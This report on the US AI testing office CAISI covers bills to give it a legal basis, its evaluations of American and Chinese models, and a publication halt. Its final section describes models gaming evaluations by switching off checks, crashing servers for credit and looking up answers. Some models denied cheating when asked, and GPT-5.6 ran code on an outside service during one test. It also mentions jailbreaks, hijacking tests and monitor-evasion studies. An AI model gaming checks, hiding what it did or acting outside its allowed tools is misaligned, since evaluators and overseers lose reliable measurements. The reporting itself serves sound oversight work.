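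### Bills to give the office a legal basis

Congress could settle some of these questions by writing the office's duties into law. Two proposals from the first half of 2026 would do this while keeping the office mainly a centre of expertise.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the office | $20 million | $100 million |
| Legal basis | Writes its current role into law | Writes a larger role into law |
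| Place in government | Orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department |
| New powers | None; the study would consider them | Licenses and oversees private auditors |
| Last known stage | House science committee approved it in June | Discussion draft, not introduced by July |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the more modest of the two. It would protect the office from closure and might help it attract experts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the office could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

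The study in that bill could matter more in the long run. Some lawmakers have considered moving the office to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and already works with AI companies on its supercomputers. But moving the office to the Defense Department could revive the worry from May that companies and foreign customers would distrust tests run by a security agency.

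Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act. It would address the accord's main weakness by requiring companies to use auditors licensed by the office, though companies still wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. After the bill stalled over its effect on state laws, its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. Transformer wrote that Congress might take up the section on auditors after the November elections.

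The SAFE AI Act and the two other bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December are tougher, because they would let a regulator block dangerous models. After the July break-ins, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model before release.

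None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the AI Security and Innovation Act doesn't appear to have had a vote in the full House. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about four weeks before the companies' January deadlines under the accord. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new one.

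## What the testing has produced so far

The public knows little about what CAISI has found in American models since spring 2026, and most of what it does know comes from the companies. CAISI has published far more about Chinese models, and its most detailed recent scores for American models appear as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones.

### American models, company by company

The table lists what companies and officials have disclosed about CAISI's tests of particular models. It doesn't cover the safety reports for Google's Gemini 4, xAI's Grok or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the absence of those models doesn't mean that CAISI found nothing in them.

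| Model | What CAISI tested, and when | What it found | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Biology and hacking ability, before release | No broad increase in biology over GPT-5; better at hacking than earlier GPT models | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber | Subjects not stated; before release, according to OpenAI | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Subjects not stated; during the limited preview | Nothing stated | "Many changes" during talks with officials, none specified |
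| Anthropic Mythos Preview | Hacking, programming, science and mathematics; by July | Best of four models at writing exploits | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | Safeguards, including the fixes made after the June shutdown | Strong safeguards, according to Anthropic; first fixes inadequate, according to a US official | Further fixes before the model returned |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

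CAISI's objections reportedly led to a specific repair to Fable 5. CAISI and the NSA made those objections while the Commerce Department was keeping the model offline. No other entry here links a CAISI finding to a change in a model.

The GPT-5.5 entry is the fullest account of a test before release, but it is easy to misread because OpenAI also published biology results from the non-profit SecureBio that sound much more worrying. SecureBio found that a late version of the model beat every human expert score on its tests of biology knowledge, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a "critical biosecurity consideration".

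Both results can be right. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with human experts and other leading models, while CAISI measured only the change since GPT-5.

### Why the system cards credit the British institute

In July, Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the UK AI Security Institute had found but none that CAISI had found.

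OpenAI's cards also changed between April and July. The GPT-5.5 card had separate entries for CAISI in its chapters on biology and hacking. The same chapters of the GPT-5.6 card described outside tests by SecureBio, Irregular and the British institute, but none by CAISI, although CAISI had tested the model during its preview.

Secrecy is a good explanation for that change, because in June, between the two cards, officials told CAISI to stop publishing. They may have asked OpenAI to leave the results out too, or CAISI may have stopped giving the company text it could print. But companies were not completely banned from discussing CAISI's work, since Anthropic described CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards on 30 June. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to avoid embarrassment, because it published the British institute's universal jailbreaks, which were embarrassing.

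The April card listed no weaknesses from CAISI because of the type of testing, not because of secrecy. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described CAISI's tests of what the model could do, while the British institute also tested the model's safeguards. Tests of ability produce a score rather than the list of things to fix that comes from attacking safeguards. Transformer's comparison therefore partly reflects what each institute tested.

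Attacking safeguards properly also takes a lot of staff time. The British institute attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds. That summer it also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. In June and July, CAISI's much smaller staff worked on Fable's fixes, GPT-5.6 and two Chinese models.

CAISI may also have started testing GPT-5.6 late. Four private firms began attacking the model's safeguards on 3 June. The only CAISI tests whose dates are public took place after the preview began on 26 June, less than two weeks before general release.

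Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was carrying on as usual, though it may have done less testing than before. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since its staff found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. I think the most likely explanation is that CAISI had too few people to do much safeguard testing and, after June, was also less free to report what it did.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

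On 1 May, before the instruction to stop publishing, CAISI (2026) released its evaluation of V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The evaluation compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using nine benchmarks in hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. All four models are now well behind the best.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
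|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

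CAISI calculated the overall rating with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability, θ<sub>i</sub>, and each task *j* has a difficulty, δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

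GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any task were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

By this measure V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also used two sets of unpublished questions, whose answers a developer would have had less chance to train on, and V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both.

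The eight-month figure is an average of very different gaps. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test, but nearly every model did so well on it that the test hardly separated them. In hacking, V4 Pro scored 32%, less than half of GPT-5.5's score, and CAISI estimated that 32% from only some of the tasks. CAISI reasonably gave each of the five subjects equal weight, but for an official worried about hacking, the hacking score is more useful than the average.

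DeepSeek's V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar enough in price and ability. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI compared it with American models, including Mythos Preview, which most people couldn't use.

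| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | No result | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3% | 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
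| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, from causing a crash to running its own code. Mythos Preview was clearly the best at this, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the hacking challenges. The British institute had also found that the two models performed similarly on its own tests.

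In these ability tests, the American models ran with their external filters off but their trained refusals still in place, so their scores may be a little low. CAISI used the models through cloud services rather than running the weights itself. The May announcement left open what kind of access CAISI gets and how many of their safeguards developers remove, and these details answer both questions, at least for these tests.

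CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four in hacking. The second figure fits the British estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

China's estimated overall lag fell from eight months to six between the two reports, but some of that apparent progress may come from a change of tests. CAISI dropped the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro did badly, and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared except the hacking challenges.

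Private testers were more impressed than CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI, because ExploitBench starts after someone has found the flaw. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into attacks, as Opus 4.6 was.

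CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards:

- **Hacking requests:** It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten long exploit-writing tasks, which didn't have an openly malicious purpose.
- **Biology:** It answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.
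- **Hijacking:** None of 31 publicly known attacks diverted it from the user's task. Against attacks that CAISI's software designed for each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025, which would benefit a business that uses it to read email. Its refusals matter less because its weights are public.

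### The scope of the publication halt

CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026). That was more than five weeks after officials had reportedly told it to pause public reports. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

So the halt either didn't cover Chinese models, allowed exceptions for them, or had ended by mid-July. It is least likely to have ended by then, because it was tied to the June order and agencies didn't finish the testing framework until August. News reports in November overstated the halt by saying that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027.

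Despite the halt, CAISI also published results for three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in its GLM-5.2 report. All three were already well known, and other testers had published results for at least two of them. These dates best fit a restriction on separate reports about American models, particularly new ones. CAISI had published hardly any such reports since 2024, so the halt may mainly have kept it from starting to publish them regularly.

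CAISI continued to publish the reports on Chinese models that Senator Budd had defended. Representative Khanna had complained that research on how Chinese models manipulate content was missing, and this still had some basis, because neither the V4 Pro report nor the GLM-5.2 report tested for Communist Party talking points. But the V4 Pro report came out before the halt, so CAISI had already left that subject out once.

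UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, a model whose weights were due for public release, completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the attack, three months earlier in April. Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the best models at writing exploits. It failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets, while they did so on about 20.

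### Models that cheat in tests

All these scores depend on models solving the tasks as the testers intended. In December 2025, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reported that CAISI had used an AI tool to search its old test records and found models cheating. The paper defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

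They divided the cases into two kinds. In "solution contamination", a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't. For example, some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and others downloaded a newer version of a program in which the bug was already fixed. In "grader gaming", a model tricks the automatic scoring. For example, some models switched off the checks that would have shown their code was wrong, and others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

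| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Attempts that succeeded by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The first three rates are too low to affect most comparisons, but the last could change a ranking. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. One solves 30 properly, while the other solves 26 properly and gets credit for five more by crashing the server. The second model scores higher, 31% to 30%, although it is worse at the skill the test is supposed to measure. NIST's *Background* likewise says that cheating effectively penalises models that stick more closely to the instructions.

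Cheating on tests may become more common as models improve. NIST cited an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common tests that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more.

In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the British institute had tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat. The models often didn't admit it when asked. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, that model tried to cheat in 12% of the institute's samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. These figures can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because they include failed attempts and come from different tasks. On one impossible task, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

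A model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out, so marking every cheat as a failure could understate a model's ability, while giving full marks could overstate it. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had this problem with GPT-5.6. The result depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating that the group didn't consider it a reliable measure of the model's ability.

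The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, which Hamin and Edelman suggested. They also suggested reading the records of each test, giving models clear rules, and agreeing on which tools models may use in each benchmark. Private questions help because a model can't look up a walkthrough that nobody has published, but they don't stop it from crashing a server.

Readers also need to know how testers handled cheating by the models. CAISI reported the settings, computing limits and margins of error for its GLM-5.2 assessment, but no cheating rates. OpenAI published only a few sentences about CAISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI checked for cheating.
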